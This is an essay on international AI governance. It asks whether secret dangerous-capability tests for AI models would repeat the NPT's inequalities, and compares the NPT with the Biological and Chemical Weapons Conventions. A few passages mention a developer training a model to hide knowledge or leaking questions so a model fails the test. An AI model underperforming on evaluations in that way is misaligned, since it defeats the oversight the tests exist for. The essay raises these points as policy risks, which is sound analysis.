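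*Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) describes secret rules and directives behind American surveillance, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings, as well as secret legal interpretations. These interpretations are the closest parallel to premise 2, because people may be able to read a law without knowing how officials interpret it.

The first premise needs a qualification. As Mokrosinska explains, Fuller, Raz and H. L. A. Hart all accepted that people need not know rules that aren't meant to guide them. Most citizens, for example, don't need to know the regulations for dentists. Fuller even allowed that a law about research into a new weapon might stay secret. A defender of secret tests could argue that the answer key guides only the graders, so nobody else needs to know it. But the developer needs to know what the treaty forbids, because it has to decide how to train its model and will lose the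 product if it guesses wrong.

The second premise depends on how negotiators draft the treaty. Drink-driving laws in many countries set a limit on alcohol in the blood. Few drivers know how a breath-testing machine works, but they can know what the law forbids, because the machine only supplies evidence that someone has broken the law. If the law instead banned anyone who failed the breath test from driving, the machine's workings would be part of the rule.

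Similarly, a treaty could restrict any model that makes a beginner at least twice as likely to complete a step towards a weapon, and use a secret test as evidence. Or it could restrict any model that scores above 70 per cent on the secret test. The objection succeeds against the second treaty but fails against the first, as long as someone can show when a test result is wrong.

Hart described a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. A treaty with a public standard would work the same way if nobody could challenge the author state's grading. Hearing appeals based on secret evidence is a separate and difficult problem.

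School exams offer a more familiar defence of secret tests. A pupil taking a chemistry exam hasn't seen the questions, but people don't regard the exam as secret law, because she has had the syllabus for two years, can read the marking schemes for past papers, and can appeal if her grade looks wrong. The questions are kept secret because, if she knew them in advance, the exam would measure her memory more than her knowledge of chemistry.

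This is a good argument for keeping the questions secret, but a weaker one for hiding the marking scheme. The treaty body still couldn't publish a full rubric for a weapons test, even an old test, because the rubric would help a weapon-maker. A detailed syllabus could also be misused. Pupils use a syllabus to learn chemistry, as the examiners intend, whereas a developer might use one to remove dangerous knowledge from its model, which would be welcome, or to train the model to hide what it knows about the listed topics.

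The comparison with school exams is weakest for the examiners. A chemistry teacher who doubts a grade can read the pupil's answers and argue about them, because chemistry isn't secret. A physicist from a state without nuclear weapons might not be able to do the same for a question about warhead design. A state that writes the test may also have a conflict of interest that exam boards usually don't, because it may be grading its own companies' competitors.

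### Deciding in public to keep a secret

Even if some items have to be secret, someone must decide which ones and for how long. *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) describes a dilemma about such decisions. Citizens can't consent to policies they know nothing about, but some policies they want would fail if everyone knew the details. For example, if a tax office published its exact method for choosing which returns to audit, cheats would learn to avoid being audited.

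Thompson argues that secrecy can be justified if officials decide in public to keep the secret. He calls this second-order publicity about first-order secrecy. The tax office's method is the first-order secret, and the legislature can openly debate the second-order question of whether to let the office keep it secret.

Mokrosinska offers another argument for accepting some secrets. Democratic decisions can bind citizens who think them mistaken, so their authority doesn't depend on citizens approving of the details. She concludes that such decisions can also bind citizens who don't know the details, as long as officials stay within publicly agreed limits and someone can hold them to account. The argument helps author states, but disagreeing with a test item differs from not knowing what it is, because a government that can't read the item can't explain why it is mistaken and try to persuade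 the others.

A secret test's legitimacy also depends on whether people know the secret exists. A secret is shallow if people know that it exists but not what it contains, and deep if they don't know that it exists. A treaty body would have a shallow secret if it announced that a test had 120 confidential questions about nuclear weapon design. It would have a deep one if it also ran an unannounced test and let the results affect its decision. Thompson's principle rules out the unannounced test, because the public can't debate a secret it doesn't know exists.

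Immanuel Kant proposed a related test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. An author state could announce that it hides the questions to stop developers from training on them, and the policy would work just as well, but it could hardly announce that it chooses questions on which its competitors' models will score highly. Kant's test is hypothetical, though, and governments easily assume that the public would agree with them, so Thompson requires them to find out whether it does.

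An open debate about secrecy may still be poorly informed. If an author state says that an item is too dangerous to publish, most of the other parties can't check that claim without reading the item. Sagar (2007) notes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that elections are similarly a poor check on officials if voters lack the information to judge their performance. Officials also tend to keep too much secret. An American commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded in the 1990s that a culture of secrecy had spread through the government with little oversight.

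Author states may reply that security requires secrecy. A 2026 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog argues that governments claiming an emergency exception to the normal limits on their power must identify a principle that permits it. For a secret test, the parties could require the author state to let at least one reviewer from outside its government read each withheld item, and to justify to that reviewer why it is withheld. They could also vote every few years on whether to continue the secrecy.

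### What the parties would have to publish

These arguments suggest, as a working rule, that the treaty body should publish anything about a test that an honest author could disclose without helping someone to make a weapon or a developer to cheat. The parties need to know the test's purpose and the rules for reviewing it before they can sensibly debate whether to keep the items secret. Developers need to know the domain and threshold to understand what the treaty forbids. Anyone comparing the test with an open substitute needs its method and error rates, and anyone checking for favouritism needs to know who wrote it.

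The entries below are invented, for a test of help with nuclear weapon design.

| Published | Example | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deciding whether the treaty covers a model, and nothing else | Nothing |
| Domain | Help with weapon design for trained physicists who have never worked on weapons | The specific design problems |
| Method | 120 open questions, software tools allowed, two graders for each answer | The questions and answer key |
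| Error rates | 5 per cent false alarms and 10 per cent misses, with the basis for each estimate | The answers behind the estimates |
| Authors | The states that wrote the test and those that checked it | The names of individual scientists |
| Threshold | 60 per cent, where physicists without the model average 35 | Nothing |
| Rules of review | Who can request a review, and when the parties next vote on secrecy | Weapons information used in a review |

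Publishing the error rates could change whether a government supports a decision. Suppose 2 in every 100 models are dangerous. With the error rates in the table, the test would cover, on average, 1.8 of the 2 dangerous models and 4.9 of the 98 harmless ones. A covered model would therefore have about a 27 per cent chance of being dangerous (1.8 ÷ 6.7). If the false alarm rate were 10 per cent instead of 5, the chance would fall to about 16 per cent. A government that thinks a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful restriction would want to cover only models with more than a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, so it should support the decision in the first case and oppose it in the second.

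Nobody could measure these rates directly, because that would require knowing which models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The treaty body would have to estimate them from proxy tasks and expert judgement, and the estimates might be poor. It should still publish the estimates and its reasoning so that other governments' statisticians can challenge both.

The threshold is much easier to publish than the test itself. A developer that knows the threshold can aim to stay just below it, which is no problem if the model's ability really is below it. The threshold also reflects a choice about how much risk is acceptable, and holding weapons secrets gives a state no special right to make that choice for everyone else.

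## Unequal states in the NPT, equal states in the Biological Weapons Convention

The NPT is the obvious warning for anyone designing an AI treaty that gives a few governments a special role because of what they know about weapons. Critics often call it unequal, and it is unequal in five ways. The privileged class of nuclear-weapon states is closed to newcomers, and its duties differ from those of the non-nuclear-weapon states. Only the non-nuclear-weapon states have to admit inspectors, the law keeps knowledge of weapon-making among the nuclear-weapon states, and the promises made in return remain largely unkept. A treaty could have any of these faults without the rest. The Biological Weapons Convention, which dates from the same period, has hardly any of them.

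### The articles

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The definition is in Article IX, among the rules on signing and ratifying. India missed the date by seven years, so it can't qualify under this definition. A nuclear-weapon state that scrapped its whole arsenal would still belong to the class, because it would still have exploded a device before 1967. Amending the definition requires the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of the five can keep other states out of the class.

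The two classes make different promises. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to make or acquire them, or seek help in making them.

Article I also gives the gap in knowledge a legal basis. If an American weapons scientist explained to a Brazilian colleague why a warhead design would fail, that could count as helping Brazil make a weapon. The same explanation to a British colleague would not breach the article, because its ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. (The United States and Britain have exchanged weapon-design information for decades.) An author state could therefore cite the NPT as a reason to show a test item to one ally but not another.

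It is uncertain how far that reason applies. According to an analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it is unclear what counts as assistance, encouragement, inducement or even manufacture under the treaty. The analysis cites two of the treaty's negotiators, who quoted an American official's assurance to the Senate that the treaty would cover building a prototype. Reading an exam question about a warhead falls far short of that, though a good enough question might help someone already trying to build one.

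The NPT's drafters recognized that states without nuclear knowledge might want some of its benefits. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of such explosions through an international body on which they would have "adequate representation", at a price that excluded research costs. Nobody digs canals this way today, so the arrangement never had a proper trial.

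Inspection under the NPT is also unequal. Article III requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though each has volunteered some civil facilities of its choosing for inspection. Most NPT members have tolerated these one-sided inspections for half a century, which fits poorly with a common assumption, described by Becker-Jakob (2011), that verification works only with equal standards for all and a just balance of rights and duties.

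In return, Article IV of the treaty recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. Article VI commits each party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Both articles are worded to apply equally to all parties. But Article VI sets no deadline, and it is much easier for inspectors to check whether Japan has diverted plutonium than for anyone to check whether Russia is negotiating in good faith.

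The record on Article VI is mixed at best. The world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 that had fallen to 12,241, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The two countries now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

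### "Nuclear apartheid"

States objected to the NPT from the start. When the UN General Assembly voted on the draft in June 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it and 21 states abstained, according to the roll call that the IAEA printed with the treaty's text. India, Brazil and France were among those abstaining, although France had exploded its first bomb in 1960 and would be one of the states the treaty favoured. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Dombey quotes France's complaint in a diplomatic note that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the rest. France joined the treaty in 1992.

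The best-known version of the complaint comes from India. A few months after India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He asked why deterrence should not work in India if it works in the West. The five recognised powers keep their weapons because they think they are safer with them. India can make the same argument for its own weapons unless the five are wrong, in which case they should disarm. Singh would have accepted either universal disarmament or equal security for everyone.

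His phrase "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" described different standards of national security. He counted as protected both the five nuclear-weapon states and the many countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. By his account, only Africa and southern Asia lacked this protection. Belgium and Bangladesh, for example, have the same status under the NPT, but only Belgium has nuclear-armed allies pledged to defend it.

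Singh thought the NPT's extension in 1995 had made matters much worse. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which the parties had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely and, as he saw it, unconditionally. This made permanent a status that the five nuclear-weapon states could have lost when the treaty ran out, and the states without the weapons gave up a chance to bargain.

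Singh exposes an inconsistency in the position of the five, but that inconsistency is a poor argument for India's tests. Under the heading "Join the Club", he declared that India was now a nuclear-weapon state and that this was not a status for others to grant. That may have made India more equal to China, but it did nothing for states without nuclear weapons, such as Bangladesh. Pakistan tested its own weapons about two weeks after India, so India's pursuit of equal security also gave it a new nuclear-armed neighbour.

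South Africa can make this complaint with more authority because it gave up its own nuclear weapons. It too invoked apartheid to describe the NPT system in 2015, according to United Nations University. South Africa (2026) told the latest review conference that states relying on nuclear weapons for their own security "cannot credibly champion non-proliferation", and that such double standards undermine the treaty's legitimacy. It called Article VI the only article that had seen no substantive progress in five decades. At the previous conference, South Africa had objected that the nuclear-weapon states kept asking others to do more against proliferation without keeping their own side of the bargain.

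Critics of the NPT have also written the treaty they would prefer. By May 2015, 107 states had endorsed a pledge to fill the legal gap on prohibiting nuclear weapons, as Common Dreams (2015) reported, and some campaigners wanted to start without the nuclear-armed states. The result was the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, which forbids every party to make, possess or use them, with no exception for a privileged class. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so for now the treaty offers equality only among states that had no nuclear weapons to give up. South Africa presents it as a way of carrying out Article VI of the NPT and insists that it doesn't replace the NPT. South Africa therefore differs from India, which refused to join the NPT, in wanting the nuclear-armed states to keep their commitments under it.

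### Why unequal states joined anyway

Defenders of the NPT can point out that nearly every state has joined it. It has 191 parties, and only India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Sudan remain outside, according to the Global Governance Forum (2024). Members knew the terms when they joined, and Article X lets them leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. Brazil, which abstained in 1968, joined thirty years later.

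Consent is weaker evidence than these numbers suggest, for the reason Buchanan and Keohane give about weak states. Enthusiastic support might be stronger evidence. Graham and Shaw (1998), one of whom had been a leading American negotiator at the 1995 conference, credit Australia, Canada and Japan with a significant part in the extension effort. None of the three has nuclear weapons, but all have American protection, so Singh could reply that they were helping to preserve a system that already benefited them.

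The stronger defence is that the treaty makes states without nuclear weapons safer. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the NPT and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, which makes 36 pairs that could in principle fight a nuclear war. With 35 such states, there would be 595. This is a crude measure, since most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but the danger grows much faster than the number of states. Nobody knows how much of the restraint is due to the treaty, and how much to American alliances or the cost of a weapons programme.

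This defence also explains the one-sided inspections. States without weapons bear the burden of being inspected, but they also get much of the benefit. Argentina gains a good deal from inspections of Brazilian reactors and little from inspections of French ones, because France is allowed nuclear weapons anyway.

All of this shows that most states are better off with the NPT than without it, but not that the five nuclear-weapon states have kept their side of the bargain. A state can benefit from the treaty and still be owed what the five promised.

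### The conference of 2026

Parties to the NPT meet roughly every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one. It was the third in a row to fail, which Elbahtimy notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* had never happened before. An opponent of the NPT might see this as proof that the treaty's inequality has finally broken it.

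In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goodman (2026) argues that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies the three issues. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying. In 2026 the dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of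 Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

Even this regional dispute was partly about the treaty's two classes of states. Iran complained that two nuclear-armed states had bombed the inspected facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. But AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that the United States had accused Iran of violating the treaty, and that Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. The United States and Iran would probably have clashed under an equal treaty too.

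Chatham House agrees that Iran was the primary cause, but thinks something else might have prevented agreement on the document if Iran had not. Its account of the drafting supports the critics more than the failure itself does. The nuclear-weapon states had the negotiators remove language calling on them to begin disarmament talks, or even to pursue discussions urgently, along with mild requests for transparency about their arsenals. They did this while accusing one another of reckless build-ups and secret tests. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that a passage on nuclear sharing and the protection that nuclear-armed states extend to allies had become non-committal by the third revision and was gone from the fourth draft. Campaigners at Reaching Critical Will, quoted by InDepthNews, said the text "conveys the sense that it was written by the nuclear-armed States".

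The other parties did defeat American attempts to delete support for the treaty banning nuclear tests, and the final draft would have given them structured discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' reports at the next conference. But if Iran and the United States had settled their differences, the conference might well have adopted a document that asked those five states for little more than "constructive dialogue". Agreement at a conference is therefore a poor measure of how fairly the treaty works.

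Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), writing for the UN's disarmament research institute in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found that the disputes continued across disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which cover nearly everything the treaty promises. The NPT still remains in force, and its parties will not hold another review conference until 2031.

### One rule for everyone

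The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, four years after the NPT. The Global Governance Forum notes that it was the first multilateral treaty to prohibit an entire category of weapons. Several governments had biological weapons or had recently had them, but the negotiators wrote the same ban for every party. They could instead have picked a cutoff date and recognised those governments as legitimate possessors.

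The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help "any non-nuclear-weapon State" make nuclear weapons, whereas Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids every party to help "any State" make biological weapons. Britain therefore may not help the United States make them, just as it may not help Brazil.

| Form of inequality | NPT | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Closed membership | Five recognised possessors, fixed by date | No recognised possessors |
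| Unequal duties | Only non-nuclear-weapon states give up the weapons | Every party gives up the weapons |
| Unequal inspection | Compulsory for non-nuclear-weapon states | No routine inspection of anyone |
| Unequal knowledge | The five may help one another make weapons | No party may help another make weapons |
| Unkept promises | Disarmament talks with no deadline | Possessors had nine months to destroy or convert their stocks |

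The convention's equal rules did not prevent cheating. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after joining. The convention had no inspectors, so the other parties had little chance of proving the violation. The NPT, despite its unequal rules, has a much better system for catching cheats. Parties to the convention could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, as did the other four states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

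A treaty can ban weapons equally for all its parties and still provide for inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention does both, and its inspectorate can visit every party. States that declared chemical weapons had more duties than the rest, since they had to destroy their stocks under the inspectors' supervision, and they gained no privileges.

*Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* argues that fairness matters more to the survival of the nuclear regime than to that of the chemical or biological weapons regimes. India refused to join the NPT but was an original party to both the biological and chemical conventions. Singh attributed this to India's commitment to universal and non-discriminatory disarmament.

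Knowledge of biological weapons is unequal in practice because only some parties can afford laboratories for defensive research, but this currently gives them no special status in law. If an AI treaty let only the leading biodefence powers write its biological tests, it would create a privileged class that the Biological Weapons Convention does not have. It would do so even though university scientists have already shown that they can write and validate many of the tests themselves.

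## Would secret tests repeat the inequality of the NPT?

An AI treaty could impose the same rules on every party, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, and still let a few governments write the secret tests that decide which models those rules restrict. The case for calling this a second NPT runs roughly as follows:

1. Treaty coverage is costly.
2. A capability test decides which models the treaty covers.
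3. Only secret-holding states can write the test.
4. Other states can't check it.
5. The states that write it have an interest in the results.
6. Critics condemn the NPT for binding states on terms like these.
7. Secret tests would therefore repeat the inequality of the NPT.

### The premises one by one

Most countries have no company that builds leading AI models, so a coverage decision has little direct effect on them, and such states can be keen on restrictions. Ireland, which had no prospect of building nuclear weapons, proposed an agreement in 1958 to stop their spread, and in 1968 it was the first state to sign the NPT. But a country without an AI company may hope to have one later, and a wrongly cleared model could harm it as much as anyone.

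A treaty can use more than one test, which weakens the claim that a secret test determines coverage. Suppose a treaty has nine open tests and one secret test, and covers any model that scores above the threshold on at least one of them. It covers 30 of 100 models, and the open tests alone would have caught 27, so the secret test decided three cases. Those three may matter most, since the only reason to have a secret test is to catch dangerous models that open tests miss. The state that wrote the secret test also had a say in the 70 clearances, because a high score on its test would have reversed any of them.

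University scientists have already written and validated biological tests without weapons secrets, so the claim that only states holding such secrets can do this is false for much of biology. The claim is most plausible for nuclear weapon design, where the NPT helps keep it true. If Brazil wanted its physicists to learn enough about warheads to grade a model's answers, it would struggle to find anyone who could lawfully teach them, and it has promised not to build a warhead, so they could not learn that way either. Even an AI treaty with no rules about who may write tests could therefore leave the nuclear tests to the states that already hold the secrets.

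Other states can check a good deal without reading the test, such as whether the testers ran the agreed version, but they have more trouble checking whether it measures dangerous capabilities correctly. If the answer key treats a useless method as a route to a bomb, even an honest tester will repeat the error with every model, and an outside statistician won't find it in the scores. Rival states that write the test could check each other's questions, but the United States and China may prefer no joint test to one that requires exchanging nuclear secrets. Even if they did read each other's questions, they might share an interest in restricting a third country's company.

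A government with a stake in the results can still want an accurate test. American and Chinese cities are obvious targets for a terrorist with a nuclear weapon, so both governments have a strong reason to want one. But they also want their own companies to win. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he didn't think China and the United States would be discussing AI if China were ahead. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he intended to "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values on this" and then take the result to the rest of the world. Bessent was talking about guardrails in general, and he may sincerely think American practice is the best available. Still, a government that sees setting the world's rules as a benefit of its technological lead will find it hard to write a neutral test.

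The comparison with the NPT is the weakest premise. Critics of that treaty complain above all that it lets five states keep weapons it forbids to everyone else. A test that every company has to take gives no one a similar exemption, although the states that write it have power over how the rule applies.

A state that grades its own companies along with their competitors can give itself an exemption that is not in the treaty. In one respect this would be worse than the NPT's exemption, because anyone can read that one in the treaty's text.

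The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion. A secret test would create one of the NPT's inequalities, unequal knowledge, and would give the states that wrote it a chance to create others.

### Whose companies would the tests bind?

Most of the companies that build leading AI models are in the United States and China, which are also nuclear-weapon states and would presumably write many of the test items on nuclear weapons. A defender of the states that write the tests could therefore object that the tests would mainly restrict those states' own companies, whereas the NPT places its heaviest duties on states without nuclear weapons. On this view, it seems odd to call the states that write the tests privileged.

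Suppose developers submit 100 models, 80 from author states and 20 from elsewhere, and a fair test covers a tenth of each group. Companies in the author states would then have eight of the ten covered models, so those states would bear four-fifths of the burden.

The totals don't show how much each country has at stake. The United States has several leading AI companies and could lose a model from one of them without losing its place in the industry. If a country with a single promising company lost a model, it might lose its only chance to enter the industry.

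The objection also assumes that the United States and China, as examiners, have the same interests. An American test would bind both OpenAI and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, and an American official might favor the test if it hurt DeepSeek more.

A more awkward problem for defenders of secret tests is that the more heavily a test falls on a state's own companies, the more reason that state has to make it easy. The concentration of the AI industry in the states that write the tests is good evidence that they wouldn't write a harsh rule merely to burden others, but it also makes them more likely to go easy on themselves.

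NPT negotiators faced a version of this problem. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against uninspected American competitors. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear facilities to the same inspections, except those with direct national security significance. He wanted to show that the United States was not asking others to accept a burden it refused for itself. The IAEA has since inspected only a small share of the eligible facilities, which makes sense because the treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons anyway.

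With AI, by contrast, testing models from the states that write the tests would be the best use of an international tester's time. A terrorist could use an American model as easily as a Korean one, and if most leading models come from those states, most of the dangerous ones probably will too. An offer like Johnson's would reassure competitors and also make everyone safer, whereas his improved safety only slightly.

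### Harsh abroad, lenient at home

A state that writes a test could bias it in either direction through small choices that look innocent. To raise the score of a rival's model, it could ask about methods that the rival's own scientists have written about at length, or give full marks for vague answers. To lower the score of one of its own models, it could leak the questions so that the developer can train the model to fail them. If it also runs the test, it could stop trying to elicit the model's full ability after a few hours and report a low score.

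The United States has shown both tendencies when judging other countries' nuclear programmes on secret evidence. A 1985 American law allowed Pakistan to receive most kinds of aid only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this through 1989, while Pakistan was an important partner against the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. Bush stopped in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. Pakistan's programme had advanced by then, but many observers thought the Soviet withdrawal better explained his decision.

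The US government made the opposite error with Iraq, an adversary. In 2002 it cited aluminium tubes bound for Iraq as evidence of a uranium enrichment programme, although its own centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy doubted this. The IAEA reported in 2003 that the tubes were probably for rockets. In both cases, officials may have believed what they said because it suited them.

To illustrate how much harm each bias might do, this example assumes that five of the same 100 models are dangerous, four from author states and one from elsewhere. A fair test misses 10 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly covers 5 per cent of harmless ones. A test that is harsh on other states always catches their dangerous model, but wrongly covers 30 per cent of their harmless ones. A test that is lenient on author states misses half their dangerous models and wrongly covers only 1 per cent of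 their harmless ones. The table gives the average results.

| Test | Dangerous models missed (of 5) | Authors' harmless models wrongly covered (of 76) | Others' harmless models wrongly covered (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Harsh on others | 0.4 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Lenient on authors | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Harshness adds nearly five wrongful restrictions, all of them on companies outside the author states. Leniency lets through 1.6 more dangerous models and saves the authors' companies from three wrongful restrictions. If missing a dangerous model is four times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the two biased tests do about the same total harm, and each does roughly half as much again as the fair test. If it is 99 times as bad, the lenient test does more than four times as much harm as the harsh one. (At that ratio the harsh test even does slightly less harm than the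 fair one, because anyone so afraid of misses should want harsher tests for everybody.)

A country with no AI companies should therefore worry mostly about leniency. Complaints about unequal treatment are more likely to be about harshness, because a company that can't sell its product will protest at once, while nobody knows to complain about a wrongly cleared model until someone misuses it. If governments judged a test by the number of appeals, they would mostly notice harshness, which matters less to most of them than leniency.

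The treaty's rule for combining tests can limit one bias at the expense of the other. If a high score on either an open test or a secret one is enough for the treaty to cover a model, a lenient secret test can't exempt a model that scores high on the open test, but a harsh one can restrict a model that scores low on it. If the treaty requires high scores on both, a harsh secret test does less damage because it can't restrict a model on its own, but the state that writes it can exempt any model it likes. Countries without AI companies should prefer the first rule, and a country with one vulnerable company might reasonably hold out for the second.

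### Four possible regimes

How far secret tests would repeat the NPT's inequality depends on whose models the treaty covers and who runs the tests. The table compares four regimes that differ on both points, using the five forms of inequality found in the NPT. In all four, author states write the secret items. The entries are judgements because the regimes are hypothetical.

| Form of inequality | International body tests every model | Authors' models are exempt | Each author tests its own models | Two rivals agree tests for themselves |
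|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed membership | For nuclear tests | For nuclear tests, with a large privilege attached | For nuclear tests | Yes, a class of two |
| Unequal duties | No | Yes | Not on paper | Outsiders have no duties |
| Unequal inspection | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody inspects outsiders |
| Unequal knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unkept promises | Possible | Likely | Possible | Possible, mainly between the rivals |

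If an international body tested every model, American companies would have the same duties as Indonesian ones and face the same testers. The states that wrote the test would still know things about it that others didn't. They might promise to retire each secret item once somebody had written a good open substitute, but without a deadline that promise could go unfulfilled, as the NPT's article on disarmament has.

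The main doubt about this regime is whether powerful states would accept it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that the IAEA's inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything so invasive. They think AI makes the problem worse where it overlaps with cyber weapons, which get nearly all their value from secrecy. Shells still work after an inspector has counted them, but a digital weapon loses much of its use once a rival knows what it is.

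Exempting author states' models would come closest to repeating the NPT's inequality, and would be harder to justify. The NPT's defenders can say that exempting five states was necessary to stop dozens of others from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that exempted author states would not cover 80 of the 100 models in the example, including four of the five dangerous ones. It would also reward any state that acquired weapons secrets, because becoming an author state would free its companies from the rules. Author states might settle for a narrower exemption for military models, which their armed forces would probably demand anyway. That would be easier to defend, as long as developers couldn't avoid the test just by selling a model to the defence ministry.

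If each author state tested its own companies' models while someone else tested everyone else's, the written duties would look equal, but author states would be tempted to be lenient with their own companies. Author states would probably find this regime the easiest to accept, because none would have to show its questions to a rival or send an unreleased model abroad. It would also require the least change from the United States, whose nuclear weapons agency already tests American models for nuclear risk.

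Two rivals that agreed on tests only for themselves would impose nothing on other countries. Their agreement would resemble the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which few Brazilians would have called unfair to their country. Each rival also has a good reason to catch the other being lenient, which gives outsiders some protection.

That protection fails if both rivals prefer a high threshold. An American negotiator might accept a weak test for Chinese models in return for a weak test for American ones, and every other country would bear part of the risk without a say in the decision. If the rivals later made access to their models or chips conditional on other countries adopting their tests, those countries would have duties too, and the regime would look much more like the NPT.

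### Is the NPT a good model for AI?

Writers on AI governance disagree about whether to copy the NPT, mostly for reasons that have little to do with secret tests. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager are cautiously in favour. They find only one multilateral arrangement for restraining the military use of advanced AI that has a strong historical precedent. They call it NPT+, a regime that limits who gets the technology and adds norms about its use. They conclude that non-proliferation "may" be the necessary foundation for governing AI, but warn that it could work less well than it has for nuclear weapons.

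Emery-Xu and colleagues also think it is too soon to tell whether this would be more feasible than the alternatives. One alternative is to verify that every state, including the great powers, obeys limits on developing and using AI. This would address more of the risks, but they find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Another is an international monopoly, in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI. This would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. They also consider one country getting so far ahead that it dominates, an outcome they think raises the most serious ethical concerns and is "perhaps not unlikely".

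Unequal rules can still constrain powerful states a little, and without a treaty, other states might have no rules to appeal to. Critics of the NPT should take this seriously. It is a reason to accept some inequality in order to get an agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement would be fair or that powerful states couldn't have offered better terms.

A regime like NPT+ would also be unequal by design. It would allow only a few countries to have advanced AI, even if every test were open and perfectly accurate. Secret tests would add another inequality, because the excluded countries couldn't read the tests that defined what they were giving up.

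In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Chatham House, 2023), Afina and Lewis rejected the nuclear model altogether, mainly for practical reasons. Nuclear weapons require materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, that are hard to get and leave traces that inspectors can measure. AI is general-purpose software, meant for mass use and easy to copy, especially when developers release it openly. Afina and Lewis also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential and catastrophic risk, and worried that such fears were distracting people from harms already happening.

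The practical argument is good against a treaty that tries to find every copy of a dangerous model, but weaker against one that tests new models before release, when there may be only one developer and a few data centres involved. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that software and data are easy to copy and steal, but they are more hopeful about control because the AI supply chain has several chokepoints and production may become concentrated among a few developers. The claim about evidence dates from June 2023, and both the models and the evidence have changed a lot since. Even so, a treaty body would need evidence that a given model could help someone make a weapon, which general alarm about AI wouldn't provide.

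Afina and Lewis would rather borrow from other fields. They suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to oversee the staged release of AI products, with audits and thorough risk assessments. For international work, they look to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence for governments, and the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise the rules on radio.

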